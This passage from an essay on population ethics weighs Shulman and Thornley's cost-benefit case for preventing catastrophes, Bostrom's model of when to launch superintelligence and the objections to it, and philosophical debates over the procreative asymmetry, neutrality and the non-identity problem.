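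Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion using the cost-benefit methods that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They look at catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. For the next century they use Ord's estimates of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war, which together come to about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade. (Ord's figure for AI is the chance of losing humanity's long-term potential. Some ways of losing it would leave most people alive, so the figure may overstate the danger to present people.)

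They propose that the United States fund prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, measures to prevent nuclear war and research on AI safety, at a cost of less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that this would reduce the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the catastrophe would kill at least five of at most nine billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. The benefit is then:

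0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 lives

181,500 lives × $7 million per life ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The $7 million is the low end of the range the Department of Transportation uses to value a life, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of dying. The last line discounts the benefit at 7 percent a year, as if all of it came at the end of the decade. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025, so their share is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the spending is worthwhile even if future generations don't matter.

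The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the least certain input. The two judge that, of all the ways the world might be given our evidence, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. If the true reduction were below about 0.08 points, the benefit to living Americans would not cover the full $400 billion. But the other inputs are deliberately cautious. With their own best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, the Department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. Part of their case also doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. They argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves just by preventing outbreaks like COVID-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion.

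Some precautions are worth much less if only present people count. A refuge where a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilization might be enormously valuable on the total view, but it would save only those few thousand of today's people. Shulman and Thornley say that refuges mostly benefit the long-term future and that governments should fund them when citizens are willing to pay.

### Speed against safety

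On the total view, almost any delay is worth accepting if it makes humanity's survival more likely. This is less clear if only present people count, because they die while they wait. Bostrom recognized this in 2003. He thought some people already alive might live long enough to enjoy the resources of other stars, and that technological forecasts were too uncertain for anyone to put the chance below, say, 1 percent. If they could live that long, failing to settle space would be a loss for them as well as for people who never exist.

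The size of that loss depends on how much one person can benefit from vast resources. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But future technology might turn resources into greater mental powers and billions of years of subjective experience, without diminishing returns. For people alive now, even a 1 percent chance of settling space within their lifetimes would then be astronomically valuable. They would want humanity to avoid catastrophe, but also to develop the technology before they died of old age.

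Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the same reasoning to developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them, but it might also kill everyone.

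His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

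(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%.

Bostrom also gives a general formula that allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before a launch and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant yearly risk m, a person can expect to live 1 ÷ m more years. Launching is therefore better for present people when (1 − x) × q₁ ÷ m₁ is greater than q₀ ÷ m₀, which rearranges to

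x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

The 97 percent figure depends on gaining more than a thousand years of life. If success would add only 20 years, people would be choosing between 40 years and a gamble on 60, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or about 33 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would be about 67 percent.

### How long to wait

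These are break-even risks for a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research can reduce the risk, waiting for a while may be better than either. Each year of waiting costs about 2.5 percent of people their chance to benefit, since that is the yearly death rate that corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. Suppose safety work cuts the risk by a tenth every year. When the risk is 50 percent, one year's work removes 5 percentage points, which easily justifies the wait. As the risk falls, each year removes less, until the deaths during another year would outweigh the extra safety. In Bostrom's basic model this happens when

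risk = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where r is the continuous rate at which safety work shrinks the risk, about 0.105 in this example. That comes to 19 percent, and a world that started at 50 percent would reach it in 9.4 years. His formulas give these results for different assumptions, with the risk falling by a tenth each year:

| | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 20% risk |
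|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 19% | 9.4 years | 0.7 years |
| 3% yearly discount on later years | 15% | 11.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 3% discount, and life after launch twice as good | 25% | 6.7 years | none |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the benefit of a launch lies centuries ahead, while the years lost to an early death count almost fully. A better life after the launch shortens the wait, but there is a limit. With a 3 percent discount rate and the same pace of safety work, launching at a risk above 34 percent would never make sense, however good life might become, because waiting would still improve people's chances of reaching that life.

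The pace of safety work has a less intuitive effect. If the risk halves every year, a world starting at 50 percent should wait about four years and launch at a risk of 3 percent. If the risk falls by only 1 percent of its value each year, launching is justified at any risk below 69 percent. The same world should then launch immediately, because waiting would reduce the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

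If the risk is 1 percent, eliminating it is worth a delay of about five months in the basic model, compared with the 10 million years or more that Bostrom allowed on the total view.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. People who care less about their tenth century of life than their first should wait somewhat longer. Safety research may go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, in which case it is often best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If an effective treatment for ageing were on the way without superintelligence, waiting as long as 50 years could make sense, because most people would survive the wait. He also warns that a badly designed pause could make things worse, for example by driving development into secret or military programmes.

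### Objections to the model

Averages hide conflicts of interest between people. Suppose again that success adds 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with 10 years left benefits from a launch at any risk below 67 percent, but for a child with 70 years left the limit is 22 percent. A launch at 30 percent risk would be a good bet for the population as a whole and a bad one for the child. Bostrom agrees that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to want an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and secure. He adds that giving priority to the worse off would probably favour going sooner. That priority would instead favour waiting if life beyond about 70 added little value, since the young would then have the most to lose. He rejects that assumption because old age would no longer bring illness and decline if the launch succeeded.

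Some online commenters on the paper raised a harsher version of the problem. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Under the simplest model, killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years would therefore be justified, which almost nobody would accept. The problem comes from adding up years of life without regard to who gets them, since a person could care only about people who exist and still think it wrong to kill some of them to benefit the others.

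Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of them should agree before anyone takes such a step. This objection is hard to answer from a person-affecting standpoint, because the people in Bostrom's model, unlike future generations, are all alive, and many are old enough to say whether they accept the risk.

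The model also measures how long and how well people live but leaves out most other things they want. Häggström expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, even if the risk were 1 percent. Other readers pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and want the world to go on. Bostrom replies to the point about children that grandparents might prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren might prefer to hurry for their grandparents' sake, so these preferences roughly cancel out.

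That seems right for relatives who are already alive. But no comparable group wants humanity to end, so nothing cancels out the wish for it to continue. Even a moderate wish changes the result a great deal. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the basic example that starts at 50 percent risk, this would extend the wait from 9.4 years to almost 20 and lower the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may care about future generations, but leaves this out of his calculations.

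Several readers also objected that the model includes no outcome worse than death. A small group in control of superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be much worse for people alive today than dying. Including that possibility would lower the highest acceptable risk, even if people who don't yet exist are given no weight.

Häggström's broader worry is that policymakers will treat the paper as an argument for haste, while Bostrom can say he only worked out what follows from one moral perspective. The paper does state that it leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work and that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Bostrom replied online that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that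 examining the parts separately is useful. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

Those are good reasons to do the calculation, but not to base the launch date on its answer. A government that mainly serves its current citizens may still care somewhat about what happens after they die, as many citizens do. In this model, caring somewhat can double the time it is worth waiting.

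## The procreative asymmetry and whether it favours extinction

If only people who will exist anyway count, nothing is wrong with creating Ben for a life of constant agony. Under the procreative asymmetry, this is wrong, but we are still free not to create happy people. Much of the asymmetry's appeal is that one idea seems to explain both halves, which Thomas expresses in terms of victims. If we create someone who we know will have a bad life, she is our victim and can complain about what we did, but if we don't create someone who would have had a good life, there is no victim, because nobody exists who missed out.

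A sceptic may ask how creating Ben could make him worse off, when otherwise he would not have existed. Thomas traces one answer, which he calls the Harm Minimization View, to the philosopher Michael McDermott. It formally gives non-existence a score of zero. The harm to a person in an outcome is the largest amount by which another option would have made her better off, and only people who exist in that outcome can be harmed in it. If Ben's life would score −1, creating him involves one unit of harm. If it would score 1, creating him involves no harm, and neither does leaving him uncreated, because he would not exist to be harmed.

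Indifference to adding good lives also fits ordinary practice. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, observes that when economists estimate the value of road safety, they ignore the descendants of the people it saves, although the descendants' combined welfare is usually much greater. He argues that having enough people competing for the world's resources does not explain this, because existing people use resources too and we go to great lengths to keep them alive.

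### What is better and what we ought to do

Philosophers use the name "procreative asymmetry" for both a claim about obligation (the deontic form) and a claim about value (the axiological form). In the axiological form, which Mogensen discusses, adding a life that is not worth living makes an outcome worse, but adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse. The part about lives worth living is called the principle of neutrality.

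A person can accept the asymmetry as a claim about duty (the deontic form) and reject it as a claim about value. Broome imagines a couple who could make the world better by having a child, and suggests that they might still do nothing wrong by remaining childless. Thomas is also open to the view that the value of an outcome depends on total welfare, but that we are not always required to produce more welfare. Someone with this view could regard extinction as an enormous loss of value and still deny that anyone has a duty to prevent it for the sake of the people who would never exist. The deontic form implies that we may choose a future with no people over one with 10^20 flourishing lives, if the choice affects nobody else and no other moral considerations apply.

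### Explanations of the asymmetry

Jan Narveson first formulated the asymmetry in 1967, according to *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*. His slogan about making people happy suggests that the asymmetry holds because morality is a concern for people who exist, so a person's happiness matters only if that person exists. This explains the permission not to create happy people more easily than it explains the prohibition on creating miserable ones, because the miserable people don't exist before we decide either.

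Jeff McMahan gave another early statement in 1981. He has since distinguished considerations that give us a reason to act from those that only cancel reasons against acting. The happiness in Ben's life might cancel the reason his suffering gives against creating him, without giving anyone a reason to create him. Melinda Roberts holds that a loss has moral weight only if the person exists in the outcome where she suffers it. Ben's loss therefore counts if someone creates him and he is miserable, but not if he would have been happy and nobody creates him, because he does not exist in that outcome.

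Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on those people existing. He rejects the idea that welfare is something to be promoted. He compares this to promising. We have reason to keep the promises we make and not to make promises we know we will break, but no reason to make promises just so that there are more kept promises. Similarly, we have reason to ensure that if a person exists, their life goes well. We can do that by giving them a good life or by not creating them, but not by creating someone who will be miserable.

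Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, examine this account critically but find it more plausible than earlier ones. The online essay *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of affairs with reasons that concern people. Even if welfare matters only because people matter, we could still have a reason to create Ben. Someone might want to create him for his own sake, so that he can have a life worth living. The comparison with promises shows how conditional reasons would work, but Frick needs a further argument to show that all our reasons to care about welfare are conditional in this way.

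### The argument for extinction

If bad lives count against creating a population and good lives don't count in favour, creating any large population seems a mistake. The philosopher Nils Holtug made this argument in 2004, and Mogensen quotes it. Holtug imagines the last few inhabitants of Earth deciding whether to have children. Among the billions of people who would follow, a few would surely be miserable. Their misery would count against creating them, while the happiness of everyone else would count for nothing, so it would be better to let humanity die out.

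This reasoning makes a longer future look worse. Suppose that 10^16 more people will live if humanity survives, and that one in every 10,000 has a life worth −10 and the rest have lives worth 10. On the total view, those people add almost 10^17 units of value. If only the bad lives count, they subtract 10^13 units. A thousand times as many people, with the same proportion of bad lives, would subtract a thousand times as much.

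Mogensen thinks the argument fails because it relies on what Frick calls the decomposition principle. On this principle, an outcome that differs from another in one bad way and one neutral way must be worse overall. This would follow if a neutral addition worked like adding zero to a negative number, but people who accept the principle of neutrality have good reason to deny that it does.

### Greedy neutrality

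To see why, let (5, 6) stand for an outcome in which Ada has welfare 5 and Ben has welfare 6, and (5, –) for one in which Ada has 5 and Ben never exists. If adding a good life left an outcome exactly as good as before, (5, 5) and (5, 6) would each be exactly as good as (5, –), and therefore as good as each other. But (5, 6) is better for Ben and no worse for Ada, so it must be better than (5, 5).

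Defenders of neutrality can avoid this by saying that (5, –) is neither better than (5, 5), nor worse, nor equally good. Broome compares this with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must choose between caring for his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. The two options may be so different that neither is better, yet they are not equally good. If so, slightly improving one need not make it better than the other.

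This solves one problem and creates another. Broome presents it with diagrams, to which Mogensen adds numbers:

| Outcome | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| (5, –) | 5 | does not exist |
| (5, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The principle of neutrality implies that (5, 1) is not worse than (5, –), because they differ only in that Ben has a good life in the first. (4, 4) is better than (5, 1), because the same people exist, their total welfare is higher and they share it equally. So (4, 4) is not worse than (5, –), because if it were, (5, 1) would be worse than (5, –) too.

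Yet only two things change between (5, –) and (4, 4). Ada loses a unit of welfare, which is bad, and Ben comes into existence with a good life, which is supposed to be neutral. Together these changes don't make the outcome worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because Ben's existence cancels out Ada's loss.

So anyone who accepts neutrality, and agrees that (4, 4) is better than (5, 1), must reject the decomposition principle. Holtug's argument needs that principle. Mogensen also shows more directly why adding a bad life along with a good one need not make things worse. Suppose that besides Ben, a third person called Cleo might exist:

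| Outcome | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, –, –) | 5 | does not exist | does not exist |
| (5, 1, 1) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| (5, −1, 5) | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Adding Ben and Cleo at welfare level 1 is neutral, so (5, 1, 1) is not worse than (5, –, –). Moving from (5, 1, 1) to (5, −1, 5) lowers Ben's welfare by 2 and raises Cleo's by 4, which is plausibly an improvement. If so, (5, −1, 5) is not worse than (5, –, –), even though Ben's life is bad and nobody had to create him.

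Someone who gives extra weight to suffering might deny that Cleo's gain makes up for pushing Ben below zero. If each unit below zero counts k times as much as a unit above it, Ben's loss is 1 + k and Cleo's gain is 4, so the change is an improvement only if k is less than 3. If Cleo were raised to 50 instead of 5, the change would be an improvement for any k below 48. The argument fails for every choice of numbers only if no gain to people with good lives can compensate for making someone's life bad. Anyone who believes that has a reason to oppose large populations that goes well beyond the asymmetry.

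The same steps apply to the future with 10^16 people. Suppose that everyone would have a welfare level of 1. By the principle of neutrality, creating them would not make the outcome worse. Now raise 9,999 of every 10,000 people to 10 and lower the remaining one to −10. Total welfare rises from 10^16 to almost 10^17. If that is an improvement, creating the mixed population is not worse than extinction. Whether it is an improvement depends on how we weigh different people's interests, especially if the bad lives would be full of extreme suffering, and the asymmetry doesn't settle that.

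### When good things disappear too

This defeats the argument that extinction would be better, but it doesn't show that survival would be better. A supporter of the asymmetry might hope to show that by appealing to something else, such as the value of humanity itself, which Frick defends. Mogensen points out that greedy neutrality can also cancel out good things. This time the outcomes are (5, –), (6, 1) and (5, 5).

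Let each pair give Ada's welfare and then Ben's, with a dash if Ben never exists. (5, 5) is better than (6, 1) because total welfare is higher and shared equally. If (6, 1) were better than (5, –), then (5, 5) would also be better than (5, –). But (5, 5) differs from (5, –) only in that Ben has a good life, which is supposed to be neutral. So (6, 1) is not better than (5, –), even though Ada gains a unit of welfare. If that unit represents whatever else is good about humanity's survival, adding future people can cancel it out.

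Greedy neutrality could even cancel the harm done to the people a catastrophe kills. Let Ada stand for everyone alive today and Ben for everyone who might come later. Suppose survival would give each of them a welfare of 10, written (10, 10), and sudden extinction would be (5, –), because Ada's life is cut short and Ben never exists. Now consider (5, 16), in which Ada's life is just as short but Ben lives very well. Judged by total welfare, (5, 16) is better than (10, 10). But by the principle of neutrality, (5, 16) is not better than (5, –). So (10, 10), which is worse than (5, 16), cannot be better than (5, –). (Someone who gives more weight to Ada's loss can replace 16 with a higher number.) On these assumptions, the sudden death of eight billion people would be neither worse nor better than humanity's survival.

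That is very hard to accept. One response is that neutrality has an upper limit. Broome allows that adding someone with an extremely good life may be an improvement. If 16 is above the limit, (5, 16) can be better than (5, –), and the argument no longer works. But then a large future population with lives that good would also be better than extinction, and accepting this means giving up part of the axiological asymmetry.

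### Whether to give up neutrality

Broome's own response is to give up neutrality as a claim about value. His main example is climate change. *Climate Change and Population Ethics* cites an estimate that in a pessimistic scenario it will kill about 7 million people a year by 2100. Climate change will also affect how many people are born, and because those people will have descendants, it will probably have a large effect on how many people ever live. Most of us would ignore this effect and conclude that climate change is bad because it kills so many people. If neutrality is greedy, we can't do that, because the change in population could make the overall effect neutral despite the deaths, whether the population rises or falls. Broome thinks we would have to conclude that climate change is probably neither good nor bad, which he considers absurd.

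He concludes that there can be at most one level of welfare at which adding a person is neutral. Adding someone above that level is good, and adding someone below it is bad. He admits that this is uncomfortable, because we can't be sure that climate change is bad until we know whether its effect on population is good or bad. Discounting future welfare would make population effects matter less, but he rejects it because valuing earlier lives more highly would make the thousands of deaths in Julius Caesar's Gallic Wars far worse than the millions in the Second World War.

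Broome also thinks people's intuitions about neutrality conflict with their intuitions about extinction. Many people drawn to neutrality believe extinction would be very bad, although it is only an extreme fall in population. This conflict is less serious for someone whose main objection to extinction is that everyone alive would die.

Other philosophers would rather reject the decomposition principle. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, argues that neutrality can be defended if we interpret it correctly. In its favour, two outcomes can be impossible to rank without being equally good, so even if climate change is neither better nor worse than its absence, we needn't be indifferent to it. It could also be wrong to kill people even if we can't rank the outcomes. But Broome's objection still has force, because most large policies affect how many people will exist,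 and a theory of value that can't rank such outcomes would give us little help in choosing between policies.

Mogensen discusses a different solution that Frick proposed later, in 2022. Frick argued that (4, 4) is worse than (5, –) after all, and that an outcome's value can depend on which other outcomes are available. If the only options are (5, –) and (5, 1), (5, 1) is not worse. But if (4, 4) is also available, choosing (5, 1) is unjust to Ben, who could have had 4, and this injustice makes (5, 1) worse than (5, –).

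Mogensen replies that these outcomes could also come about naturally, without anyone choosing them. Nobody would then have treated Ben unjustly, and the original argument that (4, 4) is not worse than (5, –) would still apply. It would be strange if (4, 4) became worse just because the outcome was up to us. Frick ranks (4, 4) lower because everyone in it is worse off than everyone in (5, –), but that is true whether or not anyone has a choice. The same reasoning wouldn't rescue Holtug's argument, because in (5, −1, 5) Cleo is just as well off as Ada.

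### Mixed and costly additions

A similar argument for extinction applies to the deontic form. In a case Thomas calls mixed addition, we can either create nobody or create Ben and Cleo with lives at 10 and Dan with a life at −1. Neither option affects anyone else. If we simply minimize harm, we have to create nobody, because only Dan would have a complaint. Any long future will include some people like Dan, so this reasoning seems to require extinction.

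Thomas answers with the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require us to do something and reasons that only justify doing it. For example, the chance to save a stranger can justify running into a burning building, which would otherwise be reckless, without making it a duty. Similarly, the good lives of Ben and Cleo might justify creating all three people without requiring us to create anyone. Pummer takes a similar approach in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. On this view, the suffering in a life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, while the happiness in it gives us only a permitting reason to create it. Pummer aims partly to avoid implausible forms of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. David Benatar defends antinatalism using a related asymmetry within a single life.

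Thomas tentatively accepts that we ought not to create a group of people whose lives would be bad on average, and that we are permitted, but not required, to create a group whose lives would be good on average.

He supports this by considering risk. Any child might have a bad life, so if even a tiny chance of that made procreation wrong, nobody could permissibly have children. It must therefore be acceptable to create a child whose prospects are good enough. Suppose that one of Ben, Cleo and Dan will have a life at −1 and the other two will have lives at 10, and that each is equally likely to be the unlucky one. Each then has an expected welfare of (10 + 10 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 6.3. If those prospects make it acceptable to create each of them, it seems acceptable to create all three, although one of them is certain to have a bad life.

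Someone who cares about complaints might object that it matters whether we know in advance that Dan will be the unlucky one. If we do, Dan has no chance of a good life, so he gains nothing from the gamble. Under Thomas's principles this makes no difference, but one could reject them for that reason. The objection has less force when we apply it to the future of humanity, because we don't know which future people will have bad lives.

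The second case is costly addition. Ada can live alone at 10, or we can create Ben and Cleo and all three will live at 9. What Thomas calls the hard verdict is that we ought not to create Ben and Cleo, because doing so makes Ada worse off. The soft verdict is that either choice is permissible.

An example from Roberts supports the hard verdict. If you can either feed a starving child or create another happy child, you ought to feed the starving one. Thomas is unsure how strongly this example supports the verdict, because our reaction may depend on the power you have over the starving child. He also finds it puzzling that creating Ben and Cleo could justify creating Dan with a bad life but could not justify making Ada slightly worse off.

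The soft verdict also gets some support from a case involving risk. Suppose we could give Eve either a one-in-three chance of existing at 10 or a certainty of existing at 9. Roberts thinks either option is permissible, and Thomas finds that plausible. Now suppose we face the same choice for three possible people, exactly one of whom would exist under the risky option. We would then be choosing between one person at 10 and three people at 9, as in costly addition.

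But the soft verdict can permit large sacrifices. Its standard form allows us to make existing people worse off to create others with good lives, as long as total welfare doesn't fall. We could reduce Ada's welfare from 10 to 1 if that would create Ben and Cleo, each with a welfare of 5. People who find that unacceptable could say that creating good lives justifies only small losses to existing people, but they would have to explain where the limit lies.

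The hard and soft verdicts could lead to different choices for the last generation in Holtug's example. If having children would make that generation even slightly worse off overall, the hard verdict implies that they ought to let humanity die out, while the soft verdict permits them to have children but doesn't require it. If having children would benefit the parents, both verdicts allow it, and that benefit is a reason to have them.

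A catastrophe that would kill everyone is different, because preventing it also saves people who already exist. Suppose that preventing it requires little sacrifice and that future lives would be good on the whole. Three of the four theories that Thomas develops from these ideas then require us to prevent it for the sake of present people, so the deontic asymmetry is compatible with a duty to save them. Under the fourth, a soft view that he finds the most natural, we weigh the benefit to present people against the misery of future bad lives before we count the good ones. In the earlier example with 10^16 future people, the bad lives come to 10^13 units of misery, far more than eight billion people could gain at 10 units each. The good lives then make preventing the catastrophe permissible, but not a duty.

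## Future people whose identity depends on our choices

A necessary-people view gives weight to everyone who will exist whatever we do, but after a few generations there may be hardly any such people. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A large policy changes where people live, when they come home from work and whom they marry, so it also changes which children they have. Those children then meet different partners and have different children. Thomas credits Parfit with the point that most of our actions eventually have wide-ranging effects on who exists.

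Suppose a government can either conserve natural resources or use them up. If it conserves them, people in 300 years will have wonderful lives, and if it uses them up, people then will have lives that are barely good. Almost nobody in the poorer future would have existed if the government had conserved the resources, so those people can't complain that it made them worse off. In *Impure Non-Identity Problem*, Tomlin (2022) calls it harm when someone is worse off than she would otherwise have been, and impersonal loss when someone comes to exist with lower wellbeing than a different person who would otherwise have existed. Using up the resources causes a huge impersonal loss but hardly any harm to people born centuries later.

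Parfit's non-identity problem arises when our choices determine who will exist. In its simplest form, we must create either Amy, whose welfare would be 1, or Bobby, whose welfare would be 100. Many supporters of person-affecting views believe that existing can't be better for someone than not existing, and that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. If so, creating Bobby is no better than creating Amy, because existing isn't better for Bobby than not existing and nobody else gains.

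The same reasoning threatens most of our reasons to care how well the far future goes. Someone who counts only harms to particular people can say that an empty galaxy is no loss. But by this reasoning, she also seems committed to saying that if people do settle the galaxy, it hardly matters whether their lives are wonderful or barely worth living.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion about Amy and Bobby. In *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, Boonin (2019) describes the problem as five plausible premises that lead to an implausible conclusion, and argues that accepting the conclusion is more satisfactory than rejecting a premise. Risberg objects, in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, that Boonin's argument would also permit us to create someone whose life is not worth living when we could have created someone else with a good life. Someone who thinks it is permissible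 to create Amy can avoid this implication by also accepting the procreative asymmetry.

### Narrow and wide views

Suppose we must create either Amy, with wellbeing 1, or Bobby, with wellbeing 100. Narrow person-affecting views allow either choice, while wide views require us to create Bobby. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley explains this difference by how the views match people across outcomes. A narrow view matches each person only with herself. A wide view does this first and then pairs the remaining people, so it treats Amy and Bobby like one person whose wellbeing could be either 1 or 100.

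The choice between narrow and wide views matters most when improving the future requires a sacrifice from present people. Suppose Ada can give up one unit of welfare so that three people with welfare 10 will live after her, instead of three different people with welfare 1. On a narrow view, Ada has a complaint if she makes the sacrifice, and nobody has a complaint if she doesn't. On a wide view, the sacrifice makes future welfare 27 units higher, so Ada ought to make it.

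Narrow views still give us some reason to care about the far future. If the three people who would otherwise exist had welfare −1, each would have a complaint about her bad life, and Thomas points out that these complaints could easily outweigh Ada's. So on these views, people today may have to make sacrifices to replace bad future lives with good ones, whoever would live them. But they have no reason to make sacrifices to replace barely good lives with wonderful ones lived by different people.

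### Thomas's wide, hard theory

Most defenders of the asymmetry state it as a single principle, which is not enough to evaluate a policy. Thomas developed several full theories. In a 2019 talk he focused on one that is wide and also "hard", meaning that we ought not to create extra people if doing so makes those who exist anyway worse off.

To compare two outcomes, call the one with more people A and the other B. (If the numbers are equal, either can be A.) The theory then adds up three amounts:

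1. the total gain or loss to necessary people if we choose A over B;
2. the difference in welfare between equal numbers of contingent people in A and B;
3. the welfare of the excess people in A, but only if it is negative.

Nobody in particular is an excess person. Thomas divides the contingent people's total welfare in A between the excess number and the rest, and the natural way to do this is to credit everyone with the average. If N is the total welfare of necessary people, c the number of contingent people and w̄ their average welfare, the score of A over B is:

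(N_A − N_B) + c_B × (w̄_A − w̄_B) + the lesser of 0 and (c_A − c_B) × w̄_A

We ought to choose A if the score is positive and B if it is negative.

Suppose Ada will have welfare 10 if she uses up some resources and 8 if she conserves them. If she uses them up, two people with welfare 3 will live after her, and if she conserves them, three different people with welfare 7 will.

| | Use up | Conserve | Score for conserving |
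|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Two contingent people in each outcome | 3 each | 7 each | +8 |
| One excess person | does not exist | 7 | 0 |
| Total | | | +6 |

Ada ought to conserve. The score for conserving would still be +6 if a thousand people followed her instead of three, because the extra good lives add nothing. If nobody would exist after her if she used up the resources, the score for conserving would be −2, and she ought to use them up. If, in that case, conserving would lead to three people with welfare −1, the score would be −5.

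The theory therefore gives no weight to population size for its own sake, but it can still give great weight to a vast future. Improvements count once for each person in the smaller of the two populations. If 10^16 people will live under either policy, raising their average welfare by a thousandth of a unit is worth 10^13 units. Eight billion people with a welfare of 10 each have a total of only 8 × 10^10 units. Someone who accepted the asymmetry to avoid sacrificing the present for the far future can still be required to do so under this theory, if the sacrifice improves future lives and doesn't just add more of them.

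### Risk

A real policy only changes the probability that certain people will exist. Thomas extends his theories to such choices with three principles, each describing changes that should not affect what we ought to do.

One principle is that each person's prospects should be assessed separately. If Ada has a 50 percent chance of getting 5 under one act where she would get 3 under the other, it doesn't matter whether this happens when a coin lands heads or tails. Another is that each possible state of the world should be assessed without regard to who is who. If, on heads, one person gains 2 and another loses 1, it doesn't matter which of them is Ada. The last principle is that multiplying the number of people with each pattern of interests by the same factor changes nothing.

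Thomas proves that, given these principles, a theory's implications for choices without risk determine its implications for every risky choice. The total view becomes a rule to maximize expected total welfare. The average view becomes a rule to maximize expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people, which can differ greatly from expected average welfare. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. On heads, one person lives at 10, and on tails, nine people live at 0. Expected average welfare is 5, but expected total welfare and the expected number of people are both 5, so their ratio is 1.

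For the wide, hard theory, we use the same formula with expected numbers and expected total welfare. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that 100 people, each with welfare 5, will live after Ada, and that anything she does will change who they are. She can give up one unit of welfare to raise that chance to 60 percent. The expected number of future people would rise from 50 to 60, but the ten excess people would have good lives and so add nothing to the score. The score is therefore −1, and she ought not to make the sacrifice. If the same sacrifice would instead raise each future person's welfare from 5 to 6 and leave the chance at 50 percent, the score would be 50 × 1 − 1 = 49, and she ought to make it.

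Thornley describes a version of the first choice in which a hard view's verdict is difficult to accept. Everyone alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no future generations unless one person scratches her finger, which hurts slightly. If only welfare matters, a hard view forbids her to scratch it, however many wonderful lives depend on her doing so.

Choices among three or more options cause a different problem. The asymmetry can make the relation "ought to choose this over that" go round in a circle, and Thomas suggests borrowing methods that voting theorists use when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A commenter called Stijn gave a counterexample in the discussion below *Teruji Thomas, 'The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term'*, a post by Pablo (2019):

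| Option | First person | A thousand others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | do not exist |
| 2 | 400 | 0 each |
| 3 | −100 | 1 each |

Option 2 beats option 1 by 300 units. Option 3 beats option 2 by 500, since the thousand others gain 1,000 and the first person loses 500. But option 1 beats option 3 by 200, because the others don't count when they exist in only one of the two outcomes, so the verdicts form a circle. Beatpath, one of the voting methods, measures a chain of victories by its weakest link. The chain from option 3 to option 1 has a strength of 300, which exceeds option 1's direct victory of 200, so option 3 wins. One person must therefore have a bad life so that a thousand others can have barely good ones, and people are drawn to person-affecting views because they want to avoid this sort of result. The problem arises only if option 2 is really available. It also counts against using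 beatpath to break the circle more than against the theory's verdicts on pairs of options, which a defender could keep.

Another commenter, MichaelStJules, doubted the principles themselves. Thomas's second principle treats tossing a coin to decide who gets a benefit the same as giving it to Ada whichever way the coin lands. Someone who thinks that everyone deserves a fair chance may care about the difference. Anyone who rejects the principle for this reason can keep the theory's treatment of choices without risk, but would need another way to extend the theory to extinction, which involves probabilities.

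### Thornley's dilemma: narrow views

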